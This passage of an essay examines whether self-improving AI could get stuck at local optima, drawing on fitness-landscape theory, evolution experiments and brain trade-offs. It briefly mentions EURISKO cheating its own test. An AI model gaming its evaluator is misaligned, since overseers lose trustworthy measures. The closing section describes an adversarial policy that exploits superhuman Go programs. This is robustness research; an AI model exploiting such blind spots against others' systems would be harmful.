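Each design differs from the next in one feature, and the only peak is 100. A climber that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight designs. With a fourth feature, the list runs through these eight with the new feature set to 0, then back through them in reverse with it set to 1, so the climb visits 16 designs. The mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty used this method to make a long climb double with each added variable, and *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes their construction as a model for many later ones. With 100 features, a climber taking a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to reach the peak.

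A greedy climber would go from 000 to 100 in one step, so the delay here comes from a bad rule for choosing moves. But a better rule does not always help. Kaznatcheev and Volgering constructed landscapes in which every uphill route from a certain starting design is exponentially long, even though each feature interacts with only a few others. Kaznatcheev had already proved in 2013 that some NK landscapes with K = 2 have this property.

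A broader result in the 2013 paper implies that, if a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory holds, no method can find even a local peak on every NK landscape with K = 2 in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. The result applies to simple climbing and to methods that use populations, combine designs or accept temporary losses.

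Kaznatcheev developed the idea in a 2019 article in *Genetics*. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, the article argues that on a hard landscape a population may keep adapting without ever reaching a local peak. Its fitness can grow effectively without bound, although the selection pressure behind each improvement slowly weakens. A self-improving AI system on such a landscape would still have a better design within reach after any realistic amount of time. Its progress would look like diminishing returns because the path to a peak is so long, rather than because of a trap or an absolute limit.

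These worst-case theorems prove that hard landscapes exist, but not that the space of AI designs is one of them. Random landscapes typically have the opposite problem, because climbs end after a few steps. Kaznatcheev studied worst cases because biologists had no good grounds for assuming any particular distribution of landscapes, and we have none for possible minds either.

Landscapes that are hard to search by climbing can be easy for other methods. Kaznatcheev and Volgering note that when interactions are sparse enough, algorithms that exploit the pattern of interactions can find the best design efficiently without climbing. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes single-peaked landscapes where choosing uphill steps at random works quickly but always choosing the steepest step can take exponentially long. A system that can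 switch between search methods is therefore less likely to stall than one that can only climb.

### Changing the neighbours

Because a local maximum depends on which moves are allowed, a searcher can sometimes remove one by changing its moves, without changing any design or score. Suppose a program has a setting from 0 to 7. The best value is 4, and the score drops by one for each unit away from it. If the setting is stored as an ordinary binary number and the searcher can change only one digit at a time, it can get stuck at 3. The value 3 is 011 and the value 4 is 100, so all three digits would have to change, and the neighbours of 3, which are 1, 2 and 7, all score worse than 3. A searcher that can add or subtract 1 instead can reach 4 from any value by moves that each raise the score.

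A different code removes the trap. If we assign the eight codes from the previous section's long climb, in order, to the values from 0 to 7, then 3 is 010 and 4 is 110. Consecutive values are always one change apart, so the searcher can go from 3 to 4. Lenat got a similar benefit when he divided EURISKO's heuristics into smaller slots.

Another option is to allow bigger changes, but the number of tests rises quickly. In the random landscape with 20 features, a searcher that can change up to three features at once has 1,350 neighbours instead of 20. The expected number of local maxima falls from about 49,900 to 776, but checking all the neighbours takes 67 times as many tests. If the searcher can change all 20 features at once, only the best design is a local maximum, but finding it may require testing every design. For a self-improving system, the important question is whether greater intelligence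 lets it choose better changes to test or only test more of them.

### Standard ways to escape

The simplest way to escape a trap is to restart from a random design and climb again. This works well if many starting points lead to a good peak. Ochoa and colleagues found that higher peaks in NK landscapes tend to be reachable from more starting points, so restarts find them more often than they would if all peaks were equally easy to reach. But as K rose, the share of designs that led to the best peak fell roughly exponentially, and the number of restarts needed to find it grew just as fast. Each restart also discards the progress of the previous climb. A self-improving system would do better to use its current version to run the search than to replace itself with a random program.

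Simulated annealing accepts a change that makes a design worse by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the searcher gradually lowers. At a temperature of 2, it accepts a loss of 2 points about 37% of the time, and at a temperature of 0.5, less than 2% of the time. In the row of six designs from the first section, the program at 8 would need to accept two such losses in a row to reach the 12. The method spends much of its time on inferior designs, and it still gets stuck if the temperature drops too quickly. Wide or deep valleys require slow cooling and many more tests.

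A searcher can also maintain a diverse population and combine parts of different designs. This helps when good designs resemble each other. Ochoa and colleagues report that local optima often cluster like this, for example in the travelling-salesman problem that Perry used, although very close to the best tour the cluster splits into several groups. But the designs have to share a limited number of tests, so each member of a population of 100 gets a hundredth of them on average. Copies of the current best design also tend to take over unless the searcher protects weaker designs that are different.

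Neutral drift means moving between designs with equal scores. A population can wander across a flat region until it reaches a design with a better neighbour. Scores don't fall along the way, but nothing guides the search, so crossing a large region can take a very long time. Drift also requires flat regions and an evaluator that accepts changes with no immediate benefit, rather than only strict improvements.

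Novelty search rewards designs for being different from those already tried and ignores their scores, because following the scores may lead a climber into a trap. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* compares it with other methods on small NK landscapes of 1,024 designs. Searching for higher fitness worked well on the smoother landscapes but much less well on the more rugged ones. In a very large space, though, almost every design is new and most are useless, so novelty search can use up its tests on differences that do not matter, and it also requires someone to decide what counts as different.

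### A toy model of escape through intelligence

None of these methods depends on the searcher becoming more intelligent. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, simulates a searcher whose range grows with its score. niplav ran the model once on each of 14 generated landscapes, which had one to eight dimensions and up to about 43 million designs. In every round, the program moved to a better adjacent design if there was one, then searched a box around its position and adopted the best design it found. Its resources also grew by 0.1% per round, reaching almost eight times their initial size after 2,048 rounds.

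Nine of the 14 runs had jumps in intelligence after the first round. Four had one jump, four had two and one had three. In one run, a single jump made the system about 16 times more intelligent. In another, the program's score rose from 11 to 246 in three rounds. It then stayed at 246 for several rounds between jumps, while its overall intelligence rose by 0.1% a round as its resources grew.

The number of jumps depends heavily on how quickly a program's search range is assumed to grow with its intelligence. In niplav's code, doubling a program's intelligence roughly quadruples the number of designs it can inspect. In one dimension, a program with an intelligence of 256 can search 65,536 steps in each direction, which covers every design in the four smallest landscapes, so no local maximum there could trap it. If range grew more slowly, or the spaces were much larger, more programs might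 have stayed stuck.

niplav was also doubtful about the landscapes, which came from an algorithm for drawing realistic mountains. They had few abrupt local maxima, and most of their designs had similar scores, whereas niplav expected most possible algorithms to be useless and a few to be extremely good. A grid may also be the wrong shape for a space of programs, which niplav thought would look more like a branching tree. In a later comment, niplav no longer really endorsed the post and wanted to rerun the model with many more samples.

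## Has evolution been trapped, and is the human brain an example?

Biologists can measure real landscapes, whereas niplav's were generated by an algorithm and Kauffman's from random numbers. They make many combinations of mutations in a gene, put each one into living cells, and measure how well the cells do. Each variant is a design, its success is the score, and one mutation is one step. Natural selection tends to spread helpful mutations and remove harmful ones, so a large population climbs but rarely crosses a valley.

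### Five mutations in one enzyme

Some bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics with an enzyme that breaks the drugs down. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations that together make the enzyme about 100,000 times as effective against the antibiotic cefotaxime. The mutations can arise one at a time in 120 different orders. To find out which orders natural selection could follow, the researchers made *E. coli* strains with each of the 32 possible combinations of mutations and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop each strain from growing.

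Only 18 of the 120 orders increase resistance at every step. In the other 102, at least one mutation has no effect or lowers resistance when it arises. For example, a mutation called M182T makes no clear difference to the original enzyme. But if another mutation, G238S, is already present, adding M182T raises the dose needed to stop the bacteria from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but less stable, and M182T restores stability.

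This landscape has no traps, despite its many closed routes. Every combination except the best has at least one neighbour with higher resistance, so there is only one peak, and a population that waits for the right mutation can always continue. Counting closed routes therefore exaggerates the difficulty. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) discusses a broader count, which includes routes that undo some mutations along the way. Of these 18 billion possible routes, only 27 go uphill throughout. A population needs only one open route, and the broader count includes nine more than the earlier one, although open routes make up a far smaller share of the total.

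### A quarter of a million variants

We can't learn much about traps from a landscape with only 32 designs. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine letters of DNA in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Four possible letters at each position give 262,144 variants, and the researchers measured 99.7% of them. They grew the variants together with the drug, in six parallel cultures, and used DNA sequencing to see which became more common.

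About 93% of the variants hardly worked at all. The researchers left out those that had no working neighbour and analysed the largest connected part of what remained, a landscape of 135,178 variants. It had 514 peaks, of which only 74 were high. They simulated a million climbs from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on a high peak. In a more realistic simulation with competing lineages, 73.1% of populations reached one.

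So many climbs ended at high peaks because uphill routes led to a typical high peak from 69% of all variants, but to a typical low peak from only 28 variants. All the high peaks had one of two similar amino acids at a particular position in the enzyme, and most successful climbs began by acquiring one of them. Detours around valleys, the kind of route Chalmers hoped extra dimensions would provide, contributed little.

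Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether this result was typical. They restored the variants that Papkou and colleagues had left out, which raised the number of peaks to 4,055. Each variant has 27 neighbours, so the formula for random landscapes predicts about 9,400 peaks, more than twice as many. On this larger landscape, 69.1% of climbs still reached the top 14% of peaks.

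They then analysed five more measured landscapes, including parts of a yeast RNA molecule, the coronavirus spike protein and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone. Across all six, the share of climbs that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. On landscapes with random scores it was about 25%, so all six real landscapes were easier to climb, though one not by much.

Getting stuck below the high peaks is therefore common in some genes and rare in others, and even a high peak is usually not the highest. But each of these landscapes covers only 4 to 15 positions, while *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA. Evolution may be able to escape some of these peaks through mutations elsewhere in the genome that the researchers didn't measure.

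### Bacteria that keep improving

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment lets the whole genome change. In 1988, Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical bacteria. Every day since then, apart from a few pauses, researchers have moved 1% of each population into fresh medium. In November 2025, they froze samples from generation 82,500, according to the experiment's *LTEE Updates*.

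The bacteria were still becoming fitter after 40,000 generations in the same environment, so they had not yet reached a peak. For *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions between evolved populations and a reference strain. All nine populations they could test became fitter between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1%.

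They compared this with predictions from two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, and it predicted a gain of only 1.3%. The other is a power law,

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. It has no ceiling, and it predicted a gain of 3.9%. According to this formula, the bacteria would become twice as fit as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, which would take nearly 120 years. These are diminishing returns that never quite end.

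The case against a ceiling is weaker than it may sound. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* reanalysed the data from the first 50,000 generations and found that the power law explained 70.1% of the variation, compared with 68.2% for the curve with a ceiling. A curve with a higher ceiling might fit the later data too. And fitness here means only success in competition with another strain. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows on its own.

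While making these small gains, most of the populations missed a much bigger one. The medium contains about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules, but the original bacteria could not use citrate under the conditions of the experiment. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population began to use a little of it. A duplicated section of DNA had put a citrate transporter gene under the control of a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. A further mutation let the cells use all the citrate, and their descendants dominated the population from about generation 33,000.

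Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why this took so long. They inserted a copy of the new arrangement into earlier strains from the same population and measured its effect on fitness. It raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, which was barely detectable, and by about 2% in the strain where it had actually arisen. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%, so those five would have had to cross a deep fitness valley to use citrate.

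Later mutations made the first step towards citrate useful again, in effect filling in the valley, so the population didn't have to cross it. A second obstacle was that, in the early years, mutations that improved growth on glucose spread so quickly that they would have driven out a lineage with a 1% advantage from citrate. Progress on glucose had to slow before the first citrate users could survive long enough to acquire the mutation that made citrate very valuable, so the slowdown was not a sign that the population was nearing a ceiling.

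Whether the other populations are trapped is disputed. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other citrate users have appeared in the experiment in another 20 years, which gives the impression that the trait depended on an unusual history. But their laboratory had produced citrate users within about 100 generations by growing *E. coli* in conditions that rewarded citrate use much more strongly. That suggests the better design is not many mutations away. The first small step towards it brings very little benefit under the daily routine in Lenski's flasks.

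### The backward retina

No laboratory experiment lasts long enough to show whether evolution can be stuck for hundreds of millions of years. The usual example of a design stuck for that long is the vertebrate eye. Light has to pass through the nerve cells that process visual signals before it reaches the light-detecting cells at the back of the retina. The optic nerve fibres start on the retina's front surface and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses and squid, which evolved their eyes separately, have light-detecting cells that face the light and no blind spot.

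In a vertebrate embryo, the retina develops from an outgrowth of the brain, and the way this tissue folds leaves the light-sensing cells facing away from the light. Turning the retina around would probably require changes to the folding, the wiring and the blood supply, and an animal with only some of these changes would see badly or not at all. The backward retina therefore looks like a local maximum relative to small mutations.

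Some biologists deny that the backward retina is a flaw. Light-detecting cells use a lot of energy and constantly renew their light-sensitive parts, and at the back of the eye they sit against a layer of tissue that supplies them and recycles the worn parts. Franze and colleagues found in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (2007) that some of the retina's support cells carry light through the nerve layers like optical fibres. Kröger and Biehlmaier argue in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina* (2009) that the arrangement saves room in small eyes. Eagles also have backward retinas and see more sharply than any octopus.

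These findings show that the arrangement does little harm now, but not that it arose because it was better. Some of its advantages may be repairs, since once light had to pass through nerve cells, natural selection would have favoured anything that helped it through. Such repairs can also deepen the valley between this design and the octopus's, because an eye partway there might lose their benefit before it gained anything from the new layout.

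Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains how genes become dependent on one another. Gene B may spread because it works well with gene A. Gene C may then spread because it works well with both. If a new version of A comes to rely on B and C, removing any of the three breaks the system, although each was once an optional improvement.

### The brain's trade-offs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Several obvious changes could make the brain more powerful, but each has a drawback.

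Faster signals need thicker nerve fibres. In a bare fibre, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as wide, with 16 times the cross-section. Myelin, a fatty insulating layer, lets a much thinner fibre reach the same speed, but doubling the speed still takes about four times the cross-section. Thicker fibres also push neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel.

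More neurons need more wiring. Grey matter holds most of the neurons' cell bodies, and white matter consists mainly of long-distance fibres. Zhang and Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex* (2000) and found that white matter grows as the 1.23 power of grey matter. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

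Smaller neurons would save space and energy, but they would be less reliable. Neurons produce signals by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and these channels sometimes open at random. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring* (2005) that in fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, these random openings would trigger too many false signals.

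A bigger brain also has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky accepts that this could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but he doubts that human heads are right at the limit. Some people have much larger heads than average, and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. In *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012), Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply, rather than when its head reaches the largest size that fits. If they are right, energy is the main constraint here too.

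If every small change would do more harm than good, the brain is at a peak. We can't tell from the trade-offs whether this peak is a local maximum or an absolute limit. That depends on whether a different kind of brain could do better, and other animals provide some evidence.

### Denser brains

Larger rodent brains have larger neurons. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, would weigh around 35 kilograms. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, because primate neurons stay about the same size in larger brains. A rodent lineage that enlarged its brain would therefore soon run into limits on weight and energy that primates mostly avoid.

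Birds pack neurons more tightly still. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 species. Parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and a macaque's is about the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain. Bird neurons may also use less energy. *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen et al., 2022) reports this result from a study of pigeons.

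Birds may have evolved such compact brains because extra weight makes flight harder. Their brains show that mammals have not reached the limit for neurons per gram or per unit of energy. The bird and mammal lineages separated more than 300 million years ago, and their brains now differ in cell size and layout, so a mammal probably could not acquire a bird's brain through a few small changes that each helped.

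Even so, a human-sized brain built like a bird's might not be more intelligent than ours. No bird has a brain near that size, and the longer connections in a brain that large might need thick fibres that would use up the space saved. Neuron counts are also a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

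### Are humans at a peak for intelligence?

To find out whether humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, we have to compare people with slightly different genes, because other species are more distant designs. The physicist Stephen Hsu did this in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). Scores on intelligence tests are partly heritable, and much of the inherited variation seems to come from thousands of common genetic variants. Each variant has a tiny effect, and to a good approximation the effects add up.

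Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects, and a coin toss decides whether a person gets the favourable version of each. The average person has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. Hsu estimated that a person with every favourable variant would be about that far above average, or more than 1,000 additional IQ points, although IQ has no clear meaning at that level.

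Nobody will ever be born with all the favourable variants by chance. But a genome at a local maximum has no better neighbours, and in this model the average person's genome has 5,000, one for each unfavourable variant. If the model is even roughly right, humans are not at a peak for intelligence. Breeders have shown how much selection can change a trait through small additive effects. In an experiment at the University of Illinois that began in 1896, about 100 generations of selection raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to about 20%, far outside the original range.

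The number 100 depends on extending a straight line a very long way. Suppose x is a person's genetic score in standard deviations from the average, and real ability is x − x²/100. At a score of 2, ability would be 1.96, and no study would detect the difference. But ability would peak at 25 when x is 50, and with all 10,000 favourable variants it would be back to zero. Almost everyone alive is within a few standard deviations of the average, so data from living people can't rule out a curve like this.

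Other objections concern the estimated effects of genetic variants. Hill, Goddard and Visscher explain in *Data and theory point to mainly additive genetic variance for complex traits* (2008) that variation can look additive even when genes interact strongly, especially if one version of a gene is rare. Some of the apparent genetic effects are due to circumstances, which parents pass on along with their genes. Howe and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing siblings, and the estimates for cognitive ability and education shrank. A variant that raises test scores may also do harm elsewhere, just as chickens bred for rapid growth often have weak legs and heart problems.

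These objections count heavily against the figure of 100 standard deviations, but much less against the claim that better neighbouring designs exist. Comparisons between siblings still find effects, and a single helpful change is enough to show that a design is not a local maximum.

If these variants help, why hasn't natural selection already spread them to everyone? Yudkowsky gives the time this takes as about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the fitness advantage. In a population of 10,000, a variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,800 generations, or roughly 46,000 years for humans. Many common variants are older than that, so they probably never had such a large and steady advantage. Either they made almost no difference to how many children people had, or their benefits came with drawbacks.

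Humans could therefore be close to a peak for reproduction while being far from one for intelligence. Kong and colleagues found some evidence that the two can even conflict. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), they report that genetic variants associated with more education became slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people who carried more of them had fewer children. Education is only loosely related to intelligence, though, and 80 years is a very short time in evolution.

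### Why aren't people already smarter?

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg test proposed improvements to human beings by asking why, if a change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They accept several kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that an old trade-off no longer applies. A brain that used 10% more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but the extra energy would matter little to someone with plenty of food. People may also value things that do not increase the number of their descendants, such as a talent for mathematics. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change, for example because it was stuck at a local optimum.

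Only the last answer involves a trap, and for intelligence the other two may be enough to explain its limits. The test keeps us from treating every human limitation as evidence of a local maximum, but it can't settle a case by itself because it is easy to invent a trade-off after the fact.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that intelligence did not become sharply harder to improve on the way to humans. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would keep the energy saving and the brain would shrink. But human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy for much of human evolution.

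He also compares the time between stages. By his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger, which would hide some increase in the difficulty of improving the brain. Yudkowsky replies that it could not hide much. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, so even one with a 3% advantage fails 94% of the time. If each improvement to the brain had brought a far smaller benefit than the last, hardly any would have spread.

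This is good evidence against a trap between early hominids and modern humans, but it is little evidence about what lies beyond, since the program in the row of six designs also climbed quickly until it stopped. Yudkowsky infers that no strong selection has favored larger brains in very recent evolution. He also acknowledges that the evidence is biased, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers.

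Yudkowsky reasons that if returns had been diminishing, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, and none has. But a landscape with local maxima could produce the same pattern if one lineage found a way up while its relatives, the other apes, stayed on lower peaks.

### Where the analogy fails

Evolution favors mutations for what they do now, not for what they might make possible later. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps cells store energy. Half a wheel is little use to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it.

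Every intermediate form also has to survive and reproduce. The bacteria that lost 20% of their fitness by taking a first step towards using citrate would have died out before they could take a second. A programmer can keep a broken program for months while repairing it, and can go back to last year's version if the repair fails. The populations in Lenski's flasks cannot go back to their ancestors, although his team can revive those ancestors from a freezer. Fitness valleys that stop evolution may therefore not stop a system that can keep broken versions of itself while it repairs them.

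Evolution also does not select for intelligence itself. It favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a brain that uses less energy or a stronger immune system may do that better than a more intelligent brain. A system that selected directly for design ability would have a different fitness landscape, in which the human brain might not be a local maximum.

Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should find each stage of building intelligence easier than evolution did. That is plausible for crossing valleys, but evolution has the advantage of testing designs on enormous numbers of organisms that live or die in the real world, where a gene cannot spread by merely appearing to help its carriers reproduce. A self-improving program has to rely on a test that takes far fewer resources, and it may find a way to cheat that test, as EURISKO did.

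## What would a local optimum look like in an artificial mind?

A local optimum should be easier to detect in an artificial mind than in ours, as long as people know what to look for, because researchers can copy an AI system, change one part, retrain it and compare the scores. They can't replace part of a person's brain with a bird's to see whether the person gets smarter. A local optimum in an AI system could take at least four forms, and each would show up in a different experiment.

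### Parts that work only together

A system can get stuck because its parts have adapted to one another, like the file writer and file reader that had to change together. Suppose an AI system has a memory that answers every query with ten rough matches, and a planner that has learned to compare all ten. Its designers have a new memory that returns one exact match and a new planner that expects one. The four combinations get these scores on a test:

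| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 70 | 60 |
| New memory | 55 | 85 |

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" for the way the parts of a general intelligence help one another, as when one process gets stuck and another supplies what it needs. Goertzel argues that a system with most of the right parts may have far less than most of the full system's ability. This is a reason not to dismiss unfinished designs, but it also suggests that a finished design would be hard to replace piece by piece. Marvin Minsky gives an extreme example from biology in *The Investment Principle*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). The genetic code does not seem especially efficient or reliable, but it has hardly changed in a billion years because changing any detail would garble so many proteins that no cell could survive.

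A system is in this trap if every single replacement lowers the score, even after the other parts have retrained, but some joint replacement raises it. Retraining matters because the old planner might learn to use exact matches with a little practice. Showing that one joint replacement helps is much easier than showing that none does, because a system with 20 parts and one alternative for each has 20 single replacements but 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

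### Old skills that crowd out new ones

Minsky's investment principle is that "our oldest ideas have unfair advantages over those that come later." Someone who has had a skill since childhood has many techniques for applying it, and a new skill has to compete with all of them. Minsky's example is a pianist who takes up the organ. Playing it like a piano works well at first, and the pianist can patch each flaw that turns up. Learning proper organ technique from scratch would probably work better in the long run, but the pianist would play badly for a while.

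A program can fall into the same trap if it always uses whichever method currently works best. Suppose its old method scores 60 and a new one scores 30, but each use would raise the new method's score by one point, up to 90. The program never chooses the new method, so the new method never improves. The program would have to accept worse results for 30 uses before the new method caught up, and for longer if the old one was also improving.

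To detect this trap, researchers could give the same new lessons to the experienced system and to a fresh copy that had never learned the old method. If the fresh copy ended up better, the old skills were holding the experienced system back. Software can also escape the trap without the months of bad performances a pianist would face, because extra computing time lets a copy practise the new method while the original keeps working.

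### A better design that is many edits away

The way a system stores its designs can keep it from reaching a better one. Suppose a school's timetabling program stores the start time of each of eight back-to-back lessons. Everyone would prefer the whole day to start an hour earlier, but moving any one lesson leaves a gap or causes a clash, so a program that makes one edit at a time and keeps only improvements would get stuck. If it instead stored the first start time and the intervals between lessons, it could move the whole day with a single edit.

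The sign of a local optimum is that small edits start to help after someone changes the representation, as they did when Lenat divided EURISKO's heuristics into smaller slots. A recent example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, its creator explains that each layer of DeepMind's original AlphaZero network combined information only from nearby points, so information needed many layers to cross the board. Wu added components that collect information from the whole board within one layer, and the network became much stronger. The old network could in principle have passed the same information along step by step, but it would have had to learn how during training.

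### A test that rewards existing strengths

An evaluator can also stop a system from improving by testing mostly what the system already does well. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, 95 of a familiar kind and 5 of an unfamiliar kind. The current system solves all the familiar tasks and none of the unfamiliar ones, so it scores 95. A proposed replacement solves 85 of the familiar tasks and all 5 unfamiliar ones, so it scores 90 and the evaluator rejects it. But if both kinds of task are equally common in real use, the current system would succeed half the time and the replacement about 95% of the time.

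This trap would show up as a growing gap between the system's scores on its own test and on an independent one. Language models that train mainly on tasks with checkable answers might develop such a gap. Go programs already provide small examples. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a network that seems to have been tuned to beat very strong opponents, and warns that it may play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations. Another network, tuned only for small 9-by-9 boards, lost the ability to evaluate positions on other boards.

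An evaluator can also fail to distinguish between bad and worse. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post by Jane Street, the trading firm behind KataGo, programs that optimize only for winning play extremely poorly once they are far behind. Every move then has almost the same chance of winning, close to zero, so they have no basis for choosing. KataGo also optimizes for score, so it favors moves that lose by 5 points over moves that lose by 50.

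### Pareto traps

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, propose a mathematical definition of such traps. They describe a system by its whole path through time and total each of two or more costs along that path, such as effort and missed opportunities. One path dominates another if it is no higher on any cost and lower on at least one. A "Pareto trap" is a set of paths that no nearby path dominates, although some distant path does. To reach that distant path, the system would have to let at least one cost rise temporarily. The best result available inside the trap is the system's "dynamic intelligence ceiling".

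Truong and Truong distinguish four types of trap:

- In a local basin, every small departure from the current path raises at least one cost.
- A narrow corridor has a single way out, which requires a precise series of changes.
- On an optimality plateau, no path dominates any other, so nothing pushes the system to leave.
- In an attractor loop, the system repeats the same behaviours because each repetition reinforces them.

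They also propose a Trap Escape Difficulty Index,

TEDI = αD + βS + γB

where D is the distance to a better path, S measures how rigid the trap's structure is, and B measures how rigid the system's behaviour is. The index runs from 0 for a trap that is trivial to escape to 1 for one that is practically inescapable. The weights α, β and γ must add up to 1, but otherwise they are a matter of choice, not measurement. Truong and Truong give no values for them and no standard procedure for estimating the index in a large system.

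Which trap counts as worse can depend on the weights. Suppose one trap has D = 0.9 and S = B = 0.2, and another has B = 0.8 and D = S = 0.2. If D has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the first trap scores 0.62 and the second 0.32. If B has the weight of 0.6 instead, the first scores 0.34 and the second 0.56.

The only demonstration is a minimal model with six levels of complexity and 30 time steps. At each step an agent can stay at its level, move up one level or attempt a larger, higher-cost jump. At the bottom level, the combined cost is 1.1 per step for staying and 2.8 for moving up. An agent that always chooses the option with the lowest immediate cost therefore stays at the bottom, at a total cost of 33. Moving up once and then staying there would have reduced the total to 21.65. The agent that escapes does so because Truong and Truong gave it a rule to move up.

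This model does not contain a Pareto trap by the paper's own definition. The agent at the bottom level incurs the lowest possible immediate cost, so no other path can be at least as good on every cost. The paper's general proof that such traps exist has a similar flaw. It selects the trapped paths from those that no other path dominates, then states that other paths dominate them. Pareto traps surely exist, since with only one cost they are much like ordinary local optima. But this model demonstrates the harm of looking only one step ahead, because an agent that compared costs over five steps would have left the bottom level.

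### What self-play misses

The best-documented candidate for a trap in a real AI system is a weakness in superhuman Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of these programs, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then examines the positions that the suggested moves lead to. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself and trains its network to predict the search's chosen moves and the winner. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

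The weakness of self-play is that both sides make the same mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. Its owner does not defend it, and the opponent, using the same network, does not attack it. The group survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the rating. The network can correct the mistake only if one side stumbles on the attack often enough to affect training.

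Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for mistakes of this kind by training another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers gave KataGo a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

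The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large loop-shaped group, then captured it. Without search, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 games. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most games. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

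Even amateurs can beat the attacker, so it had found a specific gap in KataGo's knowledge rather than a better way to play. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, humans need the head start. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and more time for a match against KataGo, which he won 2–1.

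### Three attempts to fix it

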